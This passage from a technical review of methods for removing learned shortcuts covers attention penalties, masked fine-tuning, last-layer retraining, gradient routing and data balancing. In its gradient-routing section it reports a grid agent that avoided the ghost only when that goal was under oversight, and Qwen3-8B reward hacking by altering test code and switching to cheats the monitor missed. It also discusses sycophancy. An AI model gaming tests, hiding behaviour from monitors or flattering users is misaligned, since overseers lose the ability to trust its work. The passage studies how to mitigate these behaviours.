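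Attention penalties may suit shortcuts that depend on single words better. Hate-speech classifiers, for example, often flag harmless sentences because they contain a word such as "woman" or "Muslim". Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, discouraged BERT from concentrating its attention on a few words. They averaged the attention over the heads in each layer and rewarded a high entropy:

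H_i = −Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

The entropy is low when word *i* attends to only a few words and high when word *i* attends to many. On English sentences built to test for this bias, the method raised AUC from 71.0% to 80.1%, and performance on ordinary test data also rose slightly. On Italian sentences, AUC stayed just below the 50% expected from guessing. The method needs no list of problem words, but the penalty could also weaken grammatical heads, since they too attend to only a few words.

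In image models, *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalizes reliance on background areas but does not target specific heads. *CARE* (2026) regularizes individual heads to encourage them to attend to different parts of an image, but it does not target a particular shortcut.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head in an image classifier that looks like an ideal target for a penalty. The head attended to text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays instead of the lungs. It did this on 123 of 200 images, and still did on 121 of those 123 after they fine-tuned all the model's layers on X-rays. When they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head attended more to the lungs, but they did not try penalizing it.

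But ablating this head in a fine-tuned classifier changed only 5% of the diagnoses, and it changed them about equally often whether or not the head had been attending to the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information. The classifier may instead hardly use the text, since the head already attended to it before any training on X-rays. In either case, penalizing this head alone could correct where it attends without changing the diagnoses.

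## Does fine-tuning only selected components repair a shortcut?

Masked fine-tuning updates only selected weights and can keep an ordinary loss, unlike an attention penalty, which changes the loss but lets training adjust every weight.

θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ ∇L)

Here θ is the list of weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. The mask *m* has a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each frozen one, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With weights (0.5, −0.2), gradient (2, 4), η = 0.1 and mask (1, 0), the new weights are (0.3, −0.2).

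The mask controls where the network changes, but the training data still determine what it learns. Suppose the role check in the second toy model has an adjustable weight *w*:

score = c − w · o · v

If *w* is too small to correct swapped pairs, the ideal mask would unfreeze only *w*. But the gradient for *w* is proportional to o · v, which is zero for every pair whose roles are not swapped. Even with the ideal mask, training would never change *w* unless the data included some swapped pairs.

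Masked fine-tuning can be used to improve a skill with little compute and without disturbing the model's other abilities, or to replace a shortcut. These two aims are easy to confuse, but a model that gets more answers right after a small update may still be using the same shortcut.

### Improving a skill with a small update

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, pursued the first aim. They wanted language models to do better on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematical word problems built from 100 templates. Their method has three steps:

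1. Find the pivotal token, where a solution goes wrong. The researchers take a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, feed the model longer and longer beginnings of the incorrect one, and let it finish each. The pivotal token is the first one that turns the final answer from right to wrong. In one solution, the model still gets the right answer after "6 girls were absent, but", and adding the word "no" makes it fail. If the model's default answer is wrong, they look for the token that makes it right.
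2. Find the components that favour the better token. Each attention head's query, key and value matrices and each MLP neuron get a mask value m_i between 0 and 1, which changes the component's output from h_i to (1 + m_i)h_i. Training adjusts the mask values to widen the gap between the scores of the better and worse tokens, with a penalty on the sum of the mask values to keep the selection small.
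3. Update the weights of the selected components only, again to widen that gap.

The table compares this with updating all components on the same pivotal tokens and with LoRA training on complete solutions. Gains are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Components selected (%) | Gain, selected only | Gain, all components | Gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 1.59 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
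| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 0.17 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 11.4% is a rise of 11.4 percentage points, from 41.1% to 52.5%, or a relative gain of 28%. It came from fine-tuning 1.59% of components, the largest of the four selections.

Restricting the update to selected components made little difference to the gains, and finding the right token mattered more. When Prakash and colleagues used the first token at which the two solutions differ, the gains from updating only the selected components fell to between 2.6 and 4.1 points.

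The selective update and the update to all components both had small side effects. Neither lowered a score by more than 0.6 points on four tests of general knowledge and truthfulness. Selection helped more with the cruder choice of token, where Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on the trivia test when all components could change and 0.4 points when only the selected ones could.

LoFiT (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) gives better evidence that selection matters. For each task, it selects between 3% and 10% of a model's attention heads and trains a vector to add to each head's output. Heads selected for a task could work better on it than heads selected for a different task.

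Neither experiment began with a known shortcut, so neither shows that a selective update can remove one. Prakash and colleagues also used the same templates for their training and test problems, so the models may have learned something specific to those templates.

A selection made before training can also become outdated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer science questions. They found the 800 components most important for arithmetic and updated only those. This worked better than updating all components, but no better than updating 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. The arithmetic circuit had moved during training, especially its attention components.

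When Chen and colleagues instead selected the circuit that ordinary fine-tuning had produced, accuracy improved on both tasks, but this method requires completing the ordinary fine-tuning first. Choosing components beforehand may be a bigger problem for someone trying to replace a shortcut, because the components that currently matter are the ones the shortcut uses. BERT's counter-heuristic heads started contributing late, so a mask chosen earlier might have frozen them.

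### Retraining only the last layer

The best-known selective method for shortcuts changes only the last layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the network's features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train the whole network on the biased data as usual. They then freeze the features and fit a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. For Waterbirds, this set would contain equal numbers of each combination of bird and background.

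The method suits a network that has learned to recognize both birds and backgrounds but gives the background too much weight, as in the first toy model. The method matched or beat the best existing methods on popular benchmarks. It also reduced large image networks' reliance on backgrounds and textures after minutes of training on one graphics processor.

Later researchers reported gains even without balancing the groups in the second set, which suggested that retraining the last layer might itself improve robustness. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in each stage while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the second set was better balanced than the first. Worst-group accuracy was similar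 whether they trained the whole network or retrained only the last layer on data with a given ratio.

Some methods seem to need no information about groups but balance them indirectly. One of these, automatic feature reweighting, gives each example in the second set a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

where *p* is the probability the original network gave to the right answer. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.9. Since a network that relies on backgrounds does badly on birds in unusual places, these photographs get more weight.

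So the improvement comes mainly from the data. Freezing the features means that training takes little compute and that a developer needs group labels for only a small set of examples. Hill and colleagues found no such benefit on MNLI, where the shortcut is to treat negation words in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction. They balanced only the classes, which were already balanced, and ordinary training gave better worst-group accuracy than every version of last-layer retraining.

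### Tuning one block at a time

The last layer is not always the best part to change. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took networks trained on one dataset and tuned a single block of layers on a small amount of new data. Tuning the first block worked best for images with noise or blur, a middle block for new varieties of familiar classes (such as different vegetables), and the last layer for shortcuts.

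The shortcut experiments used Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender predicts hair colour. The new data contained equal numbers of examples from each group.

| Dataset | Before (%) | Tune all layers (%) | Tune the best block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

These are probably worst-group accuracies, because a network that judged only by the background would get about half of a balanced set right. Tuning all layers on balanced data produced most of the improvement. Choosing the best block added 1.9 points on Waterbirds, which is about the size of the uncertainty, and 4.0 points on CelebA.

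Lee and colleagues also tried choosing layers automatically, by giving higher learning rates to layers whose gradients were large relative to their weights. On both shortcut datasets, this method performed only as well as tuning all layers.

The choice of which layers to tune matters much more when a fault is confined to one part of the network. Lee and colleagues damaged the first block of an image network by adding noise to its weights. Tuning only that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for tuning all layers and 33.7% for tuning only the last layer. If a shortcut were confined to one block in the same way, the main difficulty in repairing it would be finding that block.

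### Measuring each block's share of a shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are confined to one block of a network. They made a clean and a skewed version of each of three image datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, and a set of photographs that each had a handwritten digit in the corner. The digit was random in the clean version and almost always matched the photograph's class in the skewed version.

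They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5, with block 5 as the last layer. A ResNet-18 trained on clean digit data made errors on 4.3% of clean test photographs, and one trained on skewed data made errors on 25.3%, so the shortcut added 21 percentage points of error.

To measure how much block *B* contributes, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained two networks in parallel:

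1. The first network learns from a batch of clean photographs.
2. The second network's other blocks learn from the skewed version of the same batch.
3. The second network copies the first network's current block *B*, and the process repeats.

This gives every block the same amount of training and lets the blocks adapt to one another gradually, which would not happen if the researchers retrained some blocks afterwards.

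If errors are much lower than in a fully skewed network, the skewed version of *B* must have helped to encode the spurious feature, here the digit. Tsoy and Konstantinov also ran the experiment the other way round, with *B* from a skewed network and the other blocks trained on clean photographs. If errors then rise above those of a fully clean network, *B* has forgotten some of the core features, which identify the object itself. If E is the error on clean test photographs, the two measures are

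encoding(B) = E(skewed network) − E(clean B, others trained on skewed data)

forgetting(B) = E(skewed B, others trained on clean data) − E(clean network)

Each measure splits the added error into two parts. Subtracting encoding(B) leaves the error caused by the other blocks underusing the core features *B* provides. Subtracting forgetting(B) leaves the error caused by the other blocks amplifying the spurious feature.

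The results for the digit shortcut, as percentages of the added error, show that no single block explains it:

| Network | Largest encoding share | Sum of the six encoding shares | Largest forgetting share | Sum of the six forgetting shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 48.8 | 150.8 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.0 | 143.9 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| VGG-11 | 53.0 | 108.2 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 76.4 | 136.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

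### Why the shares do not add up to 100%

The sums differ from 100% because the blocks depend on one another. Suppose a shortcut adds 20 points of error, but only when blocks 1 and 2 both come from skewed training:

added error = 20 · a · b

Here *a* is 1 if block 1 is skewed and 0 if it is clean, and *b* is the same for block 2. Making either block clean removes all the error, so each has an encoding share of 100% and the two shares sum to 200%. Making either block skewed in an otherwise clean network adds no error, so both forgetting shares are 0%.

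Real networks fall between this case and one in which the blocks act independently. A clean block at any of several points can prevent much of the shortcut. When only one block is skewed, the others can usually make up for the core features it has lost.

Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore also measured groups of blocks, starting with block 0 and adding one block at a time. The increase at each step is that block's share, and these shares do add up to 100%, apart from rounding. For ResNet-18, they are:

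| Shortcut | Measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Encoding | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Digit | Forgetting | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Background | Encoding | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Background | Forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Gender | Encoding | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Gender | Forgetting | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

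They conclude that earlier layers mostly encode the spurious feature and later ones mostly forget the core features, but the order of counting exaggerates this pattern. In the two-block example, both blocks play the same role, but counting from the front attributes all the encoding to block 1 and all the forgetting to block 2. The order was the same for every dataset, so it can't explain why networks encode a digit earlier than gender.

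### What to freeze and what to tune

The same measurements show that freezing a layer and retraining it can have very different effects. With the digit shortcut, giving ResNet-18 a last layer from a clean network prevented only 2.7% of the added error, because the earlier blocks still learned the shortcut and passed it to the last layer. Taking blocks 0 to 4 from a clean network prevented 99.9% of the added error, even though the last layer learned from skewed data. Freezing good features therefore protects the network far more than freezing a good last layer alone.

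However, training the last layer on clean data helps a lot when the features come from a skewed network. It removed 76% of the added error in the same example, and between 67% and 88% across all the datasets and networks with the strongest skew. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' method, but a new last layer can't recover information the features have lost. These last layers were also trained on a full clean dataset while the features were still being learned, whereas a developer would usually have only a small clean set and a finished network.

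Tsoy and Konstantinov then trained networks on skewed data while freezing particular blocks or changing their learning rates. Encoding and forgetting helped predict which changes would reduce the shortcut, but the predictions explained only 32% to 54% of the variation, and they were almost useless for changes to weight decay. The best blocks to change depended on the dataset and the type of network, so a choice that works for backgrounds may fail for gender. Measuring encoding and forgetting also requires a clean version of the training data, which a developer could train on instead.

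A mask can also leave out the component that needs to change. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tuned only the last two layers of their X-ray model, and the head that attends to stamped text still did so in 122 of 123 images. The head is in layer 8 of 12, so changes to later layers can't affect what it attends to. Tuning every layer hardly helped either, which they attribute to training data in which the text still predicted the diagnosis.

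### Tuning selected parts against sycophancy

The recent experiments closest to fine-tuning a circuit against a shortcut are on sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with the user instead of giving the best-supported answer. Raters often prefer agreement, so a model can earn high ratings by agreeing, but this shortcut gives wrong answers when the user is wrong.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced supervised pinpoint tuning, which uses path patching to find attention heads that contribute to sycophancy and then fine-tunes only those heads. Later tests had mixed results. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, found it comparable to their own method, which reduced how often a model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%. But O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, found that pinpoint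 tuning barely changed Gemma-2's sycophancy on three sets of questions.

O'Brien and colleagues selected MLP neurons instead of heads. They trained a classifier to detect sycophancy from sparse autoencoder features and used its weights to choose about 3% of the neurons. They then trained only those neurons, with a gradient mask, on prompts that pressed a false belief and answers that resisted it. The table shows how often the models preferred the sycophantic answer, in percent:

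| Questions | Gemma-2-2B, before | Gemma-2-2B, after | Gemma-2-9B, before | Gemma-2-9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

The paper describes this as a reduction on all three sets, but sycophancy on political questions increased in both models. The smaller model's scores were about 50%, the same as choosing randomly between two answers, so it may have stopped following the user without learning to judge the question.

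The choice of neurons may not have mattered much. When O'Brien and colleagues chose them with a classifier trained on raw activations, the smaller model scored 50.3%, 54.0% and 86.4% on the same three sets. The two classifiers gave very different weights to the neurons, yet the results were similar. O'Brien and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen neurons, which would show whether the selection helped at all.

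Even a correct selection may contain components that the model should keep using. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) finds that the attention heads responsible for following several kinds of cues in multiple-choice questions already exist after pretraining, and that later training makes the models rely on them more. Changing these heads might reduce several biases at once. But some cues point to the right answer, and the paper's method scales the attention up or down without distinguishing them from misleading ones. Fine-tuning might teach a model the difference if the examples included both kinds.

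### Choosing which part of an update to keep

A developer can also fine-tune the whole model first and decide afterwards which changes to keep. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, split the change in each weight matrix into simple terms, ordered from largest to smallest:

W_fine-tuned − W_original = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term has a size σ_i, an output direction u_i and an input direction v_i. They kept the largest terms and deleted the rest. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups misleadingly predict toxicity, this shrank the accuracy gap associated with the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Keeping random terms or the smallest ones instead did not reproduce the effect, and neither did limiting the number of terms during training.

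Sun and Troitskii infer that the model's response to the shortcut depends on the smaller terms. GRASP, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used against emergent misalignment, relies on nearly the opposite assumption, since it blocks the largest direction of change. Both can be right for their own data, because a cue in only some comments could produce a smaller change than harmfulness in every training example. The size of a change therefore doesn't show whether it belongs to the shortcut.

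## Can training place a shortcut in parts that can be removed later?

To edit a shortcut out of a finished network, a developer has to find where training put it. The developer can instead choose before training where the shortcut should go. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that reserves a block of the network for unwanted material, restricts which training examples can update which block, and deletes the reserved block after training. The mask in gradient routing depends on the training example, whereas masked fine-tuning applies one mask to every example.

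### One training step

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned about forests. They labelled every story that contained a word such as "forest" or "tree", which came to 20% of the data. Suppose the network has a block K to keep and a block R to remove, and one batch contains an ordinary story and a forest story:

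1. Both blocks take part in predicting the words of both stories.
2. Backpropagation computes a gradient for each block from each story.
3. The mask multiplies the forest story's gradient for K by 0 and leaves the other gradients alone.
4. The optimizer adds up what remains and updates the weights.

With one weight per block, the numbers might be:

| Story | Gradient for K | Gradient for R | K after the mask | R after the mask |
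|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Forest | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight in K changes by −0.02 and the weight in R by −0.07. None of the change in K comes from the forest story. After training, the developer deletes R. Cloud and colleagues followed this deletion with very brief fine-tuning of the rest of the model on ordinary stories to repair the damage.

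### Absorption

If every forest story were labelled, a developer could leave them all out of training. Routing is more useful when some have no label. An unlabelled forest story updates both blocks, but Cloud and colleagues found that K learned less about forests from these stories than expected. With incomplete labels, routing removed more knowledge of forests than filtering out the labelled stories did, though the model also got worse at ordinary stories as they routed more data.

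They call this effect absorption. The labelled stories build features in R that also help to predict the unlabelled ones. The prediction error on those stories is then smaller, which leaves less for K to learn. For example, let the network's prediction be k + r, where each letter is one block's contribution, and let the correct value be 1:

loss = ½(k + r − 1)²

Both contributions start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. If an unlabelled story comes first, the error is −1 and *k* rises to 0.5. If a labelled story comes first, only *r* rises, to 0.5. The next unlabelled story has an error of −0.5, so *k* rises only to 0.25. If labelled stories had already raised *r* to 1, *k* would not have changed.

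Absorption can also extend to related material. Cloud and colleagues trained another model while routing only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

This works only if R is active on unlabelled data. In an older design called DEMix, ordinary and forest stories go through separate modules, so an unlabelled forest story never reaches the forest module. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption with this design.

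### Removing topics and memorized text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It masks the gradients of the weights themselves, whereas the original method masks gradients as they pass through activations, which also disturbs the updates to earlier layers. It treats three kinds of data differently:

| Data | Removable block during prediction | Updates the kept block | Updates the removable block |
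|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | On | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as wanted | Off | Yes | No |

The last row trains the kept block to work alone. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) showed why this matters in *Memorization Sinks*, where they tried plain gradient masking on memorized text. They repeated 100 stories 128 times among 20,000 others and let the repeated stories update only a set of memorization neurons. The model became worse at predicting new stories, partly because its other neurons learned nothing from the repeated ones. Deleting the memorization neurons made it worse still, and the damage grew with longer training. The other neurons had learned alongside active memorization neurons and come to depend on them, somewhat as BERT's role comparison depends on its word-matching heads.

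Their alternative, memorization sinks, updates a shared set of neurons on every text. Each text also activates its own fixed selection from a pool of "sink" neurons. In the shared neurons, training on other texts keeps overwriting the details of a repeated story but reinforces general patterns. The sinks are active less often, so the details survive there. Because the selection changes from text to text, the shared neurons can't come to depend on any particular sink.

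In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four topics (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) a small removable module in every MLP layer. Training on text about a topic always updated that topic's module and updated the shared parameters half the time.

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Imperfect labels | Cost to other abilities | Further training |
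|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues, virology | 0.7 billion | Routed only 20 words | Loss on ordinary text up 1.94, or 0.03 after repair | Virology loss still up 0.18 after retraining on two examples |
| Shilov and colleagues, Spanish | 64 million | At most 2% leakage with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled | Slightly worse English than with filtering | Tested on biology instead |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 254 million | Used an automatic classifier's labels | Equivalent to losing 5–6% of training compute | 350 steps to recover |
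| Ghosal and colleagues, repeated stories | 360 million and 1.7 billion | Tolerated 10% wrong text identifiers but not 50%, in a smaller model | Little or none on new text | Not tested |
| Roland and colleagues, four topics | 800 million | Better than filtering with half the data unlabelled | Little | About as resistant as filtering |

Leakage compares how much the kept block learned with how much a model learns in ordinary training. In one of Shilov and colleagues' runs, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the other block, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. Leakage fell as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

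Deleting the memorization sinks removed less of the shortcut. In the two larger models, it closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, so some memorization probably stayed in the shared neurons.

Retraining tests whether deletion removed the knowledge or only hid it. When Shilov and colleagues retrained their edited model on biology, it took 350 steps to match an unfiltered model, as did a model trained without biology and related subjects. A model that had learned biology and then lost it through RMU, a standard unlearning method applied after training, took 50 steps. Roland and colleagues also found routing about as resistant to retraining as filtering, but they retrained on only 512 passages and expect more training to restore some of the ability.

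In Roland and colleagues' main comparison, routing with complete labels had no clear advantage over the simpler method of training a shared model without the four topics and then adding a LoRA adapter for each. With half the data unlabelled, after a topic's module was removed, the routed model still predicted that topic as well as an ordinary model that had used 60% of its training compute. The figure was 85% for both the LoRA method and filtering. Some of the remaining ability comes from general language skill, so even perfect removal would not bring it to zero.

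Deletion sometimes damaged the rest of the network too. In the virology experiment, it initially raised the loss on ordinary text by more than the loss on virology text (1.94 against 1.69). The damage looked specific to virology only after 32 steps of repair.

Routing can also help test other editing methods. *LACUNA* (2026) uses it to place personal data in known parameters of 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, so researchers can check whether a later unlearning edit changes the right parameters.

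### Why a shortcut is harder to route

A page is usually either about virology or not, but a photograph of a duck on a pond fits both the bird rule and the background rule. Gradient routing sends the whole gradient from an example to the same place, including the part that helps the model recognize ducks. If a developer routes every photograph with a matching background to the removable block, the kept block has to learn about birds from the few photographs with mismatched backgrounds. For word overlap in MNLI, the kept block would have at most 128 informative sentence pairs to learn from. If the developer routes nothing, both blocks learn the background rule.

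Memorization sinks avoid the first problem because the shared neurons learn from every example. But they work only because training on other texts erases memorized details from the shared neurons. Almost every training photograph reinforces the background rule, so it would probably stay in the shared neurons along with the rule about birds.

Rare shortcuts are easier to route. The actor's name that Eshuijs and colleagues planted appeared in only 0.3% of film reviews, so the kept block would lose little training data if those reviews were routed elsewhere. A developer who could find all of those reviews might as well delete them, so routing would help mainly if some went unnoticed.

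There are no labels for an unknown shortcut. GRASP, the method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, searches for an unwanted direction without labels, but its mathematical guarantee does not apply when the unwanted feature and the task naturally go together. Water birds naturally occur near water, so the guarantee may not cover backgrounds.

### Routing behaviour that is hard to supervise

None of these researchers routed a cue such as a background. The closest experiments use reinforcement learning in settings where monitoring sometimes reveals how a model earned its reward. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with two goals, a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond, but the reward depended on which goal it reached only in some episodes, and the agent could see which goals were under oversight. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost when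 the ghost was under oversight and to go to a nearby ghost otherwise.

The agent trained with routing had two expert modules. When it reached a goal under oversight, only the module for that goal learned from the episode. In other episodes, the whole network learned. After training, the agent used only its diamond module. With oversight of 5% of goals, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. The intended behaviour survived the removal of the other module, but the task was simple enough for each module to learn to navigate by itself.

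*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target and return the code that tests the answer, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor detected when the model substituted a test that always passes, but not when the model deleted the check that each number is used once.

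The model was frozen and two adapters were added, one to keep and one to remove. Answers flagged by the monitor updated only the removable adapter, and all other answers updated both. Extra training on separate programming problems used only the kept adapter.

| Method | Answers that cheat (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7 |
| Penalty for flagged answers | about 26 |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22 |
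| Two adapters with routing, one deleted | 1.6 |

With the penalty, the model learned to cheat in the way the monitor didn't detect. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of answers before deletion and on almost none afterwards. On a version of the task where cheating is impossible, it scored 60.2% before reinforcement learning and 79.2% after deletion, though the paper's text gives a smaller gain of about 16 points. The model trained without routing scored about the same, so routing and deletion don't seem to have harmed the model's arithmetic.

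This is weak evidence for absorption, because the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training. The detected kind already earned full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to explore others. In smaller experiments, Ward and colleagues also failed to find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported, where unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the Spanish block.

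In one of the smaller experiments, the shortcut and the right answer appeared in the same sentence. A model with 135 million parameters answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned a bonus for using words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed", so the model learned to use that word when trained with a penalty. Under routing, the kept adapter learned nothing about bananas from the flagged answer "A banana is actually yellow". But half of the prompts offered no bonus, so the model could still learn from those.

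Ward and colleagues also trained the kept adapter by itself on the same task, with a penalty for flagged answers. Across six such environments, routing reduced cheating more than any other method tested. But without the separate training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below that of the untrained model in a third, probably because some of what the model needed had ended up in the deleted adapter.

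They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents. Half the records showed cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the edited model never did, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30%. The edited model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on honest records. Routing also outperformed the method of Riché and colleagues, which trains the unwanted adapter first, then freezes it. Without the prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and the two-adapter model without routing solved more tasks than the routed one. Each result comes from a single training run.

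Whether routing worked could depend on which kind of cheating the monitor caught. In an addition task with the same kind of bonus words, Ward and colleagues swapped the words the monitor caught with those it missed, and the edited model then cheated on about 60% of prompts. A similar swap did little harm in two other tasks. They attribute this to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the cheating in those tasks.

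Routing also failed on a sorting task where copying the unsorted list earned a reward on some prompts. Ward and colleagues made those prompts hard to tell from the others, and the model began copying every list. It then produced no correctly sorted lists for the kept adapter to learn from. A penalty worked slightly better there, because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

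## Can the choice of training data decide which solution wins?

Masks, penalties and routing all require someone to choose which components may change. Training data need no such choice, because each example produces a gradient for every weight that contributed to the answer. The first toy model, with adjustable weights, shows which examples favour the generalizing solution:

score = a · s + b · g

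Here s is the shortcut's answer and g is the generalizing solution's answer, each +1 or −1. The correct label y always equals g. With the usual loss for two classes, training on one example changes the weights in proportion to

change in a = e · y · s

change in b = e · y · g

where e is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong label.

When the two rules agree on an example, *a* and *b* grow by the same amount. When they disagree, y · s is −1, so *a* shrinks while *b* grows. Only the second kind of example separates the two rules. Because of the factor e, an example that the model already answers correctly and confidently hardly changes either weight.

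### Balancing the groups

The usual remedy for a known shortcut is to balance the data until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes the standard procedure. A developer groups the training examples by label and shortcut cue, then randomly removes examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. In the toy model, the pushes on *a* then cancel at the start of training, while every example still pushes *b* upwards.

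Cutting every group to the size of the smallest can discard most of the data. If 950 of 1,000 water birds are photographed over water and 950 of 1,000 land birds over land, the smallest groups have 50 photographs each, so four groups of 50 leave only 200 of the 2,000 photographs. On MNLI, where 261 pairs contradict the word-overlap rule, four groups of that size would contain only 1,044 pairs.

A developer can keep all the data by giving the small groups more weight in the loss. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) finds that discarding data and reweighting both give good worst-group accuracy, but that reweighting does so only if training stops at the right time. This is probably because a large network can eventually memorize the few heavily weighted examples and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

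Balancing only the classes, for example by using equal numbers of water birds and land birds, is less reliable. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that showing the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight, can make performance collapse under standard training settings. Discarding data from the larger class avoids this but lowers worst-group accuracy on some datasets.

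### When balanced data do worse

The toy model assumes that the network already computes both rules. If the network still has to learn the generalizing solution, balanced data may not be the best choice. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 is odd or even. The shortcut is to check whether the largest number is odd or even. It gives the right answer for 3, 8, 15, 5, 2, because the sum (33) and the largest number (15) are both odd. It gives the wrong answer for 3, 8, 14, 5, 1, because the sum (31) is odd but the largest number (14) is even.

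They varied *r*, the share of the 16,384 training examples on which the shortcut is right. At r = 0.5 the shortcut is no better than guessing, which is what balancing aims for. They tested each network on 2,048 lists where the shortcut is always wrong, and counted a run as generalizing if it got all of them right at any of the checks they made every 100 epochs. The table shows the percentage of 30 seeds that generalized:

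| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Two layers, one head | 10 | 27 | 53 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 43 | 77 |

As the shortcut became more reliable, the two-layer networks did better but the one-layer, one-head network did worse. At r = 0.9, the one-layer network followed the shortcut for all 15,000 epochs.

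Chou and Hoang attribute the two-layer results to shortcut saturation. When the shortcut is usually right, the network soon fits the majority of examples so well that their gradients almost vanish. The minority on which the shortcut is wrong still produces large gradients, which can reorganize the network if it has enough capacity.

The formulas above give the size of this effect. A network that knows only the shortcut gets the lowest loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of r, since that is how often it is right. The probability of the wrong label, e, is then 1 − r on an example where the shortcut works and r on one where it fails:

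average minority gradient / average majority gradient = r / (1 − r)

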